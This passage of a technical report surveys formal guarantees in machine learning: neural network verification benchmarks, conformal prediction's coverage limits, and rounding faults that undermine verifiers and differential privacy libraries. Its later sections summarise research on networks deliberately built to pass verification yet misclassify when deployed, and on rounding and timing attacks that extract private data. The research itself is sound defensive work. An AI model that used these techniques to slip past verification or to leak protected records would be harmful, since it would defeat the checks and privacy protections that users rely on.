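A company that tried these tools would probably do worse than 94 percent, because competitors propose many of the benchmarks themselves and can adjust their tools to them in advance. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) instead ran eight verifiers with their default settings, as a practitioner would, on 79 small image networks. Three verifiers that use graphics processors could handle the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. Of the 2,500 cases with these networks, 2,364 were settled by at least one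 of the three verifiers but only 1,048 by all three, so a user who picked just one could easily have missed an answer that another would have found.

Of the 2,364 answers, 2,262 were counterexamples, although each color value could change by only about 3 shades out of 255. A developer who runs a verifier on an image network like these will therefore usually learn that the network is not robust, which is useful but doesn't provide a guarantee.

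Getting a guarantee usually requires training the network to be easy to certify, which lowers its accuracy. The competition included six networks trained with some of the best methods for doing this. One of them, trained to resist changes of 8 shades, classified 57 percent of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, and the verifier could certify the correct answer for only 35 percent. Ordinary networks classify over 95 percent correctly. For changes of only 2 shades, a network of the same design classified 84 percent correctly, and the verifier could certify 66 percent.

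Checking the six networks also took a lot of computing power. About 5 percent of the 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and for one network the figure was 14 percent. A developer could wait longer for a proof but couldn't easily sell a vision system that makes so many more mistakes, so for image networks, lost accuracy seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### Specifying what a camera network should recognize

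One verification project in the car industry found early on that its network was too large for existing tools. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Eramo, Fanni and colleagues, 2022) describes an electronic rear-view mirror planned by Abinsula, an Italian technology company. Four cameras would film the road, and a network would recognize objects and alert the driver. The project's preferred network, a popular object detector called YOLO, had 109 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for patterns), while the networks in the 2021 verification competition had 11. The researchers concluded that the tools were far from able to handle YOLO, and planned to shrink the network or verify only part of it.

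By 2026 the competition had its own YOLO benchmark, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 cases. But the designers had replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network, and the images were only 52 by 52 pixels. Abinsula's cameras each produce images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, over 750 times as many.

A faster verifier still wouldn't solve the problem of specifying what to prove. The YOLO proofs establish that when pixels change slightly, at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object. A car maker wants to know whether the detector will find every pedestrian. To prove this, someone would have to write a formula for the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can. Engineers train networks for this task because they can't write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

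Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one photo with a known label and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image close to it. The proof covers only those images, so it doesn't show that the network will find the next pedestrian, who may be crouching or half hidden behind a van. A network can also be robust but wrong, if it misses the person in the original photo and in every image close to it.

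The regions are often tiny as well. One benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, and its designers give a shift of a hundredth of a millimeter as an example. Eramo and colleagues mention raindrops on a lens and graffiti on a stop sign as dangers for cars, and either can change some pixels completely. Attackers don't have to make small changes either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points to earlier work on threats beyond the bounded changes that academics usually study. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can alter it visibly, as long as people can still recognize it.

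Some researchers have tried to define more realistic regions. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a second network to slant handwritten digits as a person might. The verifier checks the classifier on every slanted version that the second network can produce within a set range. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The user still has to trust that the second network's pictures resemble real handwriting, because the proofs cover only those pictures.

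A similar benchmark for text tests small networks that recognize certain kinds of messages, such as users asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated different wordings of each message, converted each wording into a point with 30 coordinates, and used the smallest box containing these points as the region to verify. The best tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these may be harmless, because a point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof may also fail to cover wordings that the designers didn't generate.

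### Why developers leave models undefended

Few developers seem to be trying to make their models robust to small changes, even where this would be useful. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on machine-learning models. The interviews covered misleading inputs, tampering with training data, and extracting private information from a model. Twenty of the 21 had never implemented a defense against such attacks, and nearly half had not known about them.

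The participants' training rarely mentioned such attacks. Their security courses covered passwords and phishing, and several of those who knew about attacks on models had only come across them on social media or in podcasts, often by chance. Even participants who had heard of the attacks often misunderstood them. An attacker can find misleading inputs just by sending queries to a model and studying the answers, but one participant, whose company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to mislead the models.

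Participants also differed on whose job it was to defend a model, naming the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company. Security teams rarely worked with the people who built the models, and no participant monitored their models for attacks. Several said they had no time for defenses, and one thought that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year.

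Participants disagreed about whether users would accept lower accuracy in exchange for a defense against attacks. One said that a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy because the bank would lose money. Another expected customers to accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project. Neither had faced this choice with a real defense, so their answers are weaker evidence than a record of teams trying certified training and abandoning it would be.

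Only one participant, who worked for a defense contractor where attacks were a regular concern, recalled having to consider them as part of an assigned task. Even there, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it. As the incentives explanation predicts, people paid attention to attacks when their work exposed them to real attackers.

The participants' lack of defenses may often have been sensible. Many of the 21 worked on tasks such as forecasting sales, property values or the economy, where outsiders have few chances to submit a misleading input and little to gain from it. Mink and colleagues recruited them on Upwork, a website for freelancers, so they may differ from engineers at a car maker. But the recruitment material didn't mention security, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people who already cared about it.

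None of the participants knew of any ready-made defense tool, and many said they would look for one in the libraries or cloud services they already used. This suggests that including defenses in standard software would help. But these developers hadn't tried a verifier, so the interviews can't show whether they would find its guarantee useful.

### Control networks with few inputs

The case for verification is much stronger for networks that control machines. Their inputs are often a few measurements with clear meanings, such as a speed or a temperature, so an engineer can state what must never happen. A proof can also cover a whole range of operating conditions instead of only the inputs close to one example.

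The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues analyzed a prototype in which 45 small networks recommend how an aircraft should turn. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. They wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy, one of which requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

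The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of about two minutes each. One of them, the French tool PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Computing time is no longer an obstacle for networks of this size. The tools also found 47 cases in which the networks violated the stated property. But the networks are a research prototype, and the competition uses them only to test verifiers.

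Collins Aerospace, a large supplier of aircraft equipment, contributed networks that estimate how much longer a part will last from sensor readings taken during flight. Its three kinds of specification require that small sensor errors not change the estimate much, that the estimate move in the right direction when certain readings change, and that readings in a given range lead to an estimate in a given range. Seven tools settled all 62 cases. Collins also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on a 2023 report about using formal methods for such networks. This work shows serious industrial interest, but Collins presented the networks as a realistic example for future aircraft systems, so the results don't show that a regulator has approved a product based on such a proof.

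The particle physics laboratory CERN has begun to verify some of its neural network controllers. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, lists work on networks that regulate a cooling tower, steer particle beams and align crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. For the cooling tower, researchers wanted to know whether the network could ever choose a fan speed in a desired range. They could check this by asking a verifier to prove that no input leads to a speed in that range. A counterexample would be an input that produces one of the desired speeds.

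Even clear requirements take work to turn into specifications. A verifier needs a requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C" written as a mathematical statement about the network's inputs and outputs. Fink and colleagues describe a recommended process in which a safety engineer sets the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and an expert in formal methods translates it for the verifier. Few companies that run a cooling tower employ all three, and they may have to repeat the process several times because they use different concepts and often misunderstand one another.

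Verifying a controller is also technically difficult because its output affects its next input. A proof that the network turns the fan up at 58°C doesn't guarantee that the water will stay below 60°C. That depends on how quickly the tower cools the water, so the verifier also needs a mathematical model of the tower. Tools that model the network and the machine together usually cover only a limited number of steps, and most can't handle networks with many parameters.

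Engineers can sometimes avoid following every step by finding a quantity, somewhat like energy, that always falls while the controller is running. If this quantity starts below a safe level, it stays below that level, so a proof about a single step covers all future time. The 2026 competition tested this idea on a controller for a small drone with four rotors, and two tools settled all 80 cases. But the network has only 275 parameters, and the model of the drone's motion is itself a small neural network trained to approximate that motion. The proof applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate. Fink and colleagues consider finding such quantities for large networks an open research problem.

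Safety standards limit the value of a proof as well. The main standard for safety systems in the process industry, IEC 61511, doesn't cover neural networks, so a chemical plant that verified one would have no established way to count the proof toward compliance. Newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, address machine learning and recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. This gives car makers a reason to try a verifier but doesn't require them to use one, and engineers would still have to decide what to prove about a camera network.

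## Conformal prediction and what its coverage promise leaves out

Conformal prediction requires the user to choose only the share of cases in which the prediction set should contain the truth, whereas a neural network verifier needs a specification that nobody can write for a network that processes camera images. Conformal prediction also doesn't reduce accuracy and takes almost no computing power. If loss of utility were the only reason methods with guarantees see little use, conformal prediction should be common, but documented uses are scarce.

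### How to build a prediction set

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed conformal prediction in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025). The usual version is called split conformal prediction. Suppose a clinic has a model that gives each of five skin conditions a probability, and records of 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the developer did not use in training. For a target of 90 percent, the steps are:

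1. The developer sets the 99 patients aside as calibration data.
2. The program gives each of them a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. The program sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
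4. For a new patient, the program scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and returns all those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03 gets a set of two diagnoses, and a patient whose most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.95 gets a set of one. For a model that predicts a number, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error in forecasts of delivery times is 12 minutes, every new forecast gets an interval that extends 12 minutes either side.

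The theorem requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their probabilities. If X is the new patient's data, Y the true diagnosis and C(X) the prediction set, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

To prove this, we add the score of the new patient's true diagnosis to the other 99. Because every order of the 100 patients was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the true diagnosis only if that score is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10 in 100. (Tied scores can only make a miss less likely.) The proof holds for any model, however inaccurate.

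Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but developers can still break it by accident. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* points out that several coughs from one patient are not independent cases. A developer who calibrates on individual coughs may get a misleading coverage rate for new patients, so the study calibrated by patient instead.

The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. A clinic that calibrates once and keeps the threshold will have a true coverage rate somewhat above or below the target. With 99 calibration patients, the rate is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90 percent, and with 1,000 patients, within about 1 point. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a small-sample correction for choosing a threshold that will meet the target with a confidence level the user sets.

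Conformal prediction needs the model's scores for the possible answers as well as calibration data, so it can't always be used with software that a company has bought. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, a study of a program that outlines structures in medical scans, notes that its method can't be applied directly to commercial systems because it relies on these scores.

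### Trials at Husqvarna and other evidence of use

Uddin and Löfström (2023) write in *Applications of Conformal Regression on Real-world Industrial Use Cases* that conformal prediction is rarely used in industry. They tried the libraries MAPIE and crepes at Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of chainsaws and robotic lawnmowers, where Uddin was a data scientist.

One trial used conformal prediction to forecast the weekly demand for shipping containers on a route from a factory in Asia. Staff have to order containers at least four weeks ahead, and had relied on past figures and conversations between teams, without a statistical forecast. With the MAPIE library, intervals aimed at 99 percent coverage contained the true number only 80 percent of the time. Updating the intervals as new figures arrived raised this to 90 percent, which was still ten times as many misses as intended. With the crepes library,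 only one of eight variants came close to its 90 percent target. That variant also had the widest intervals, and Uddin and Löfström couldn't tell whether it had come close by chance.

The container data were a poor fit for the theorem. They covered 2017 to 2021, including the pandemic's disruption of shipping, and combining them into weekly totals left few cases for calibration.

The other trial predicted the weight of a plastic lawnmower part from 15 measurements of the molding machine, such as temperature and pressure. Using data on 3,438 molding cycles, every variant in crepes reached its 95 percent coverage target. But the part's weight must not vary by more than about 0.29 percent, and Uddin and Löfström couldn't say whether the intervals were narrow enough to be useful until the factory had run more experiments.

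Uddin and Löfström named scarce and poor-quality data as the main obstacles. They also found that most of the tools had been built for academic purposes, could not handle special events such as holidays, and had too little documentation for engineers. They added that when a model's point forecasts are bad, it is hard to justify spending time measuring their uncertainty. These lessons support the view that industry makes little use of such methods because they are hard to use, though they come from only two trials at one company.

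Research interest has grown a great deal since then. Bellotti and Zhao call the method mainstream in machine learning, and researchers have extended it to many kinds of output, including language-model answers. Evidence from industry has grown more slowly. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists applications in commercial farming, semiconductor manufacturing and recycling, and concludes that the method has shown its value to industry. But it supports each example with a research article, and researchers can publish results on a company's data without the company using the system. The same caution applies to *Out-of-Sample Hydrocarbon Production Forecasting* (2025), which puts conformal intervals around forecasts of oil production.

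Drug discovery has one of the longest records of using conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2015 and 2021 as successful real-world use. These are also research articles, so they are weak evidence that drug companies routinely use conformal prediction to choose compounds.

On the night of the 2020 US presidential election, *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to put ranges around its live estimates of the votes still to be counted. Exchangeability was uncertain, because the counties that finish counting first may differ from the rest.

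Some companies probably use the method without announcing it. A reader who works with health insurance claims reported very good coverage over long periods, in a comment on computer scientist Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. The reader had expected Covid to ruin the predictions, but it did not. One anonymous comment is only weak evidence. The reader also thought the method made sense for large batches of claims but much less for a single patient's decision, since a patient has little reason to care about average coverage across everyone else.

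Conformal prediction sacrifices little accuracy and needs little computing power, but few deployments have been documented. This suggests that lost accuracy and extra computation aren't the only reasons companies rarely use methods with formal guarantees. The need for calibration data may still be an obstacle, since a company with few labeled cases can't easily set some aside.

### Averages that hide failures

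Suppose a clinic's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 95 percent of cases in a group that makes up four-fifths of patients, and for 70 percent in the remaining fifth. The average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent, so the clinic has met its 90 percent target. But in the smaller group, the sets miss the true diagnosis in 30 percent of cases, three times the 10 percent that the target implies.

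This is marginal coverage, an average over all cases. A patient would presumably prefer conditional coverage, which requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for all possible patient data x. Researchers have proved that no method can provide useful prediction sets with this property without further assumptions about the data. A patient's exact combination of age, symptoms and test results usually hasn't occurred before, so the calibration data can't rule out that people with this combination have unusual diagnoses. To guarantee coverage for every combination, a method would need to include almost every possible diagnosis in its sets.

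People who promote the method sometimes overlook this. Hullman describes a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presented conformal prediction as providing personalized measures of uncertainty. The mistake is easy to make because the size of a prediction set does depend on the individual patient.

Developers can get a guarantee for each of a few groups by calibrating on each one separately, but only if every group has enough calibration data. At a 90 percent target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable threshold, so its prediction sets must contain every possible answer. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance, so any group that nobody thought of gets no guarantee of its own.

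### What happens when the data change

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration data. For example, a hospital may start treating older patients, or a new virus may change which illness a cough usually indicates. The original theorem then no longer guarantees coverage for the new cases, although coverage may stay high by luck, as it apparently did for the insurance claims.

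If only the mix of patients has changed, the developer can correct for this by weighting the calibration data. For instance, if patients over 70 have become twice as common relative to younger ones, each calibration patient over 70 counts twice. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction*, explain that this restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relationship between patient data and diagnosis has stayed the same. A new virus would change that relationship. In practice, developers also have to estimate the weights, which is difficult when each patient has hundreds of measurements.

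Adaptive methods instead learn from their mistakes. In a well-known version, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the program changes its working error rate αₜ after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target α of 10 percent and a γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.1 points. Nine hits balance one miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 10 percent however the data change.

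This guarantee is much weaker than the original because it covers only the average over a long period. A program that returned every possible value on nine days and an empty set on the tenth would satisfy it. The average can also take a long time to settle. With these settings, the proof allows the share of misses to differ from the target by up to 25 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts. A larger γ would reduce this worst-case error but make the intervals change width more abruptly.

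The program also needs to receive the actual outcome soon after each prediction. A forecaster of electricity demand has it the next day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Hullman warns that none of these methods protects against change unless the user adds some assumption about the changes that might occur.

### Sets too large to act on

The guarantee holds even for a bad model because the prediction sets grow until they contain the correct answer often enough. A model that ranks ten diagnoses at random needs sets of about nine to reach 90 percent coverage. Requiring higher coverage also makes the sets larger, and at 100 percent they have to include every possible answer.

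Even a good model can produce some prediction sets that are too large to use. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a network that chose the correct label out of 1,000 for 82.5 percent of ordinary photos. With a coverage target of 95 percent on 25,000 photos, more than half of the sets had at most one label, but about 5 percent had more than 100. Heavy blurring increased the typical set for a hard photo from 15 labels to about 60.

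A small set can still contain bad suggestions. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical screening with the labels that several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Coverage doesn't penalize this, because it measures only whether the set includes the true class.

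### Whether prediction sets help people decide

Suppose a doctor receives a set containing flu and meningitis. With the threshold from the earlier example, the set could be the same whether the model gave meningitis a probability of 20 percent or 45 percent. The doctor needs reliable probabilities to weigh the harm of missing meningitis against the cost of further tests, and the set does not include them.

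Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what a decision-maker wants. Most people have no well-defined best way to use a prediction set. One exception is a very cautious person who considers the worst outcome of each action across the answers in the set, then chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A doctor who decided this way would always test for meningitis. Most doctors can't work this way for every patient, so the guarantee often seems to differ from what users need.

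Conformal sets look somewhat better in experiments with people. Cresswell and colleagues, who work for the Canadian bank TD, assigned each of 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences. On each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top-three lists.

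On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with lists of three answers. For emotions, they scored 59 percent, compared with 55 percent for people with the lists. Because the coverage was the same, the benefit must have come from the size of the sets, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and varied with the model's uncertainty. Participants did best when the set had only one answer. The sets did not consistently make them faster.

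However, the model's first answer was correct for 67 percent of the Reddit comments. Participants would have done better on both the comments and the names by accepting that answer every time. People with prediction sets beat the model only on the photos.

Zhang and colleagues had 600 people each label 16 photos with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten answers or with a conformal set. The model's probabilities accompanied the top answers but not the conformal sets. The researchers had badly degraded 12 of each person's photos, for example with blur or artificial snow. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

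| Photos | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 41 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Hard, degraded photos with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 24 | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Hard, degraded photos with larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52 | 41 | 30 | 51 |

Overall, people shown conformal sets did only 3 percentage points better than people shown just the top answer. The sets helped most on hard, degraded photos when the sets were smaller. When the sets for hard, degraded photos were larger, people did just as well without help. On easy degraded photos, people with sets scored 80 percent, compared with 90 percent for people who saw only the top answer.

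The formal guarantee can't explain the success on degraded photos, because the researchers had calibrated the sets on ordinary photos. Coverage happened to stay high because the sets grew larger. Participants didn't seem to value the sets more than the other displays. They were willing to pay an average of $1.78 to use the sets again, compared with $1.84 for the top ten answers and $1.70 for the top answer.

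People might do better if they had to choose from the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. People alone were right 76 percent of the time, and the model alone 85 percent. Those who had to pick an answer from the set consistently did better than those who could also choose "Other", evidently because participants rejected sets that contained the right answer more often than they corrected sets that lacked it.

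In that study, the best coverage rate was the one that led people to the most correct answers, so the rate was tuned for that purpose and not treated as a guarantee. Requiring people to choose from the prediction set also harms anyone who would have been right alone but gets a set without the correct answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to cap how often this happens and found that a tighter cap reduces average accuracy.

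Calibrating separately for each group is the standard remedy for uneven coverage, but in another experiment with 600 people it made the sizes of the prediction sets more uneven. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), some participants guessed people's occupations from photos. With ordinary conformal sets, coverage differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between age groups. Separate calibration cut this to 2.6 points, but the largest difference in average set size rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Participants got larger, less helpful sets for the groups that the model was already worse at classifying.

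Separate calibration made the benefits more unequal on all three tasks in this experiment. Compared with no help, it raised the odds of a correct answer by 37 percent for photos of younger people and lowered them by 9 percent for photos of older people. The decline was not statistically significant, but the pattern was consistent across the tasks. The researchers recommend making set sizes equal instead, which would mean giving up equal coverage.

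All four experiments tested members of the public on simple tasks. A radiologist may know better when to distrust a set, so the results may not carry over to hospitals. The results still suggest that developers should compare conformal sets with the model's single best answer before assuming that the guarantee will help users.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Defenders of conformal prediction reply that nobody has to read the prediction sets. A program can act when the set contains one answer and refer the case to a person when it contains more. In tuberculosis screening, for example, a set containing both "infected" and "healthy" can lead to a new recording or a laboratory test, so a doctor doesn't have to interpret 90 percent coverage.

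But the automatic decisions can be wrong more often than the coverage rate suggests. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients at 90 percent coverage, and the program returns one answer for 600 of them and both possible answers for the other 400. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so all of the roughly 100 misses are among the 600 automatic decisions. About one in six of those decisions is wrong, although a manager who saw "90 percent" might expect one in ten.

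*Conformal Tradeoffs* shows that two systems with the same coverage can differ in how often they decide, how often they refer a case to a person and how often their decisions are wrong. It proposes that organizations decide in advance which rates matter to them and check those rates on separate data. The clinic in the example could aim for higher coverage to reduce automatic errors, but more patients would then need a second test, which would have to be paid for.

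Factories can use intervals in a similar way, by raising an alarm when part of an interval falls outside the permitted range. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that this approach caught over 80 percent of out-of-control batches, more than 40 times as many as single predictions did. Judging that result also requires the false alarm rate, since a program that flagged every batch would catch all the bad ones.

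Without conformal prediction, a developer could also have the model refer a case to a person whenever its highest probability is below, say, 80 percent. Conformal prediction replaces that arbitrary number with a threshold tied to a known rate of misses. This is an improvement if the clinic cares about that rate and its patients stay similar to those in the calibration data. If the clinic cares mainly about wrong automatic decisions, it can choose the cutoff by measuring those on past patients.

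## Proofs that fail in the running system

A conformal guarantee can fail because the patients change. Rounding can also break the guarantees of verifiers and differential privacy, even when nothing outside the computer changes. Their proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but real programs round almost every number they calculate. Researchers have used this difference to build networks that pass verification but get nearly every answer wrong, and to extract private data from software meant to hide it.

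### Verified networks that behave differently in use

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit version, double precision, keeps about 16. The number 10¹⁶ + 1 has 17 digits, so the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. As a result, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

Every neuron in a network adds up many numbers, and because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. The order depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can even vary between runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network computed with exact arithmetic, and practically sound if everything it proves is true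 of every output the network could produce on the system where it runs.

One test of whether verifiers' proofs hold in the running system added neurons to a small network that reads handwritten digits. The neurons compute sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single (32-bit) precision but 1 in double precision, and the result can switch the network from right answers to wrong ones. One such network got 98.11 percent of digits right in double precision and 0.11 percent in single precision. Another network's accuracy depended on the order of addition, which varied with the number of images read at once. With the same library and graphics processor, it got 0.11 percent right when it read one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it read ten.

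Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on 100 images. The verifiers included β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

| Trigger for the wrong answers | Settings in which they appeared | Verifiers that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A precision different from the verifier's | 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
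| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

These networks were deliberately designed to misbehave, which should worry a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so it matters mainly for inputs on the border between two answers. The network that was hardest to catch also never gave its wrong answers in any of the settings tried, so failing to catch it is a theoretical weakness so far.

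A practically sound verifier would have to allow for every order of addition. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and a neuron may have hundreds of inputs. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can always find the orders that give the lowest and highest results, and they prove that obvious rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, sometimes fail. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the system. For instance, if the system always adds in the same known order, the verifier can copy that order. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of decimal places, is another option because its rounding errors are easier to limit.

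A cruder method might avoid the search by widening each neuron's limits by a bound on the rounding error. In single precision, a textbook bound for a sum of n terms, added in any order, is about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the total of their absolute values. For 100 terms whose absolute values total 10, this is about 0.00006. The bound would be far larger for a sum with 2²⁴ as one of its terms, so the verifier would report an inconclusive result instead of a false proof. But the user would still have to know the precision of the deployed system and how its library computes sums.

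### How imperfect noise reveals data

Differential privacy depends on random noise, and a computer can produce only a limited set of noise values. Suppose a very crude generator can add only −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 or 1.4 to a count of patients with a disease. If 100 patients have the disease, the published count must be 98.6, 99.7, 100.3 or 101.4. If one more patient has it, the count must be 99.6, 100.7, 101.3 or 102.4. The two lists have no number in common, so a reader who knows whether everyone else has the disease can tell from the published count whether that patient does.

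Real generators produce far more values but still leave gaps. A typical program picks one of 2⁵³ evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, takes a logarithm to give the noise the right distribution, and adds the result to the true answer. Rounding at each step makes some outputs possible from one true answer but impossible from its neighbor. The ratio of such an output's probabilities under the two answers is then infinite, which breaks the guarantee for every ε. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) reported that all four publicly available general-purpose systems had this fault and that a few queries were enough to exploit it.

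Mironov also proposed a fix, the snapping mechanism, which rounds the noisy answer to a coarse grid and cuts off extreme values. The same outputs are then possible whatever the true answer was, but ε is slightly larger.

Later repairs did not always work. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) showed that the methods in three libraries, diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, were open to a new kind of rounding attack, and offered a more general solution. Using only whole-number noise avoids the gaps, but Jin, McMurtry and colleagues found in *Are We There Yet?* (2021) that programs take longer to generate some of these values than others, so someone who times the answer can learn about the noise. Their timing attack on a private sum succeeded up to 99.65 percent of the time, and their attacks on models trained with DP-SGD, which used rounding faults, succeeded up to 92.56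 percent of the time.

Rounding can also lead a program to add too little noise. The right amount depends on the most that one record can change the answer. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) found that libraries often calculated this maximum as if their sums were exact.

### The diffprivlib case

Ngong and colleagues gave data practitioners four libraries, including IBM's diffprivlib. It is easy to learn because its commands resemble those of scikit-learn, and researchers cite it widely. But in *Don't use diffprivlib*, Desfontaines advises most people to avoid it.

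Desfontaines's most serious complaint concerns rounding. The library's developers published a repair in 2021, but they showed only that it stopped one attack, not that the result was differentially private. Three months later he found a variation of the attack that defeated the repair, and told the developers. The faulty code was still in the library more than three years after that.

The library also mixes two versions of the definition. One hides the addition or removal of a record, and the other hides a change in its contents. Changing a record can move a person from one bar of a histogram to another, which alters two counts, so hiding the change takes twice as much noise. The histogram function adds only enough noise for the first version, but the function for averages is correct only under the second. A user who applies the second version throughout and asks for a histogram with an ε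 of 1 gets an ε of 2.

Ordinary flaws in data cause further leaks. If a single record contains NaN, the code for an undefined number, the library's median is also NaN. Anyone who sees the result knows that such a record exists, and in medical data a NaN might mean that a patient has not had a test. The function for averages returns a value for a dataset with one record but crashes on an empty one, so a crash also leaks information.

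When Desfontaines sent the maintainers a draft, they replied that the library was a valuable introduction to the subject and "was never envisaged to be deployed in production use cases as-is". They changed its description to make this clearer and said they expected to add newer research later. The earlier description had invited users to build their own applications with the library. Desfontaines discloses that he maintains a different library, but anyone can check his examples by running the code.

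Privacy bugs also occur in libraries other than Diffprivlib. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues, including Desfontaines, (2026) tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record and forces the noise functions to return the same values both times. Everything else the program does should then be identical, so any difference reveals a leak. The tool also checks whether one record changes the input to a noise function by more than the program claims.

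In diffprivlib's linear regression, the tool found a formula that used the lower limit of a variable where it needed the larger of the two limits. For ages from 0 to 100, the formula gives 0 instead of 10,000, so the program adds no noise to that term. Opacus, the library for training private models, used the exact number of training records in a calculation, although the definition it follows treats that number as private, which matters mainly for small datasets. The tool found no violations in the tested parts of Google's library, TensorFlow Privacy and three others, but the researchers acknowledge that this kind of test can miss faults.

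### Hazards that the theorem leaves out

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US federal agency NIST, covers many of these problems. It uses the term "privacy hazards" for common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. The table lists the main deployment hazards as described in the 2023 draft (Near and Darais, 2023). NIST says the changes for the final version made the language more precise.

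| Part of the system | How the protection can fail |
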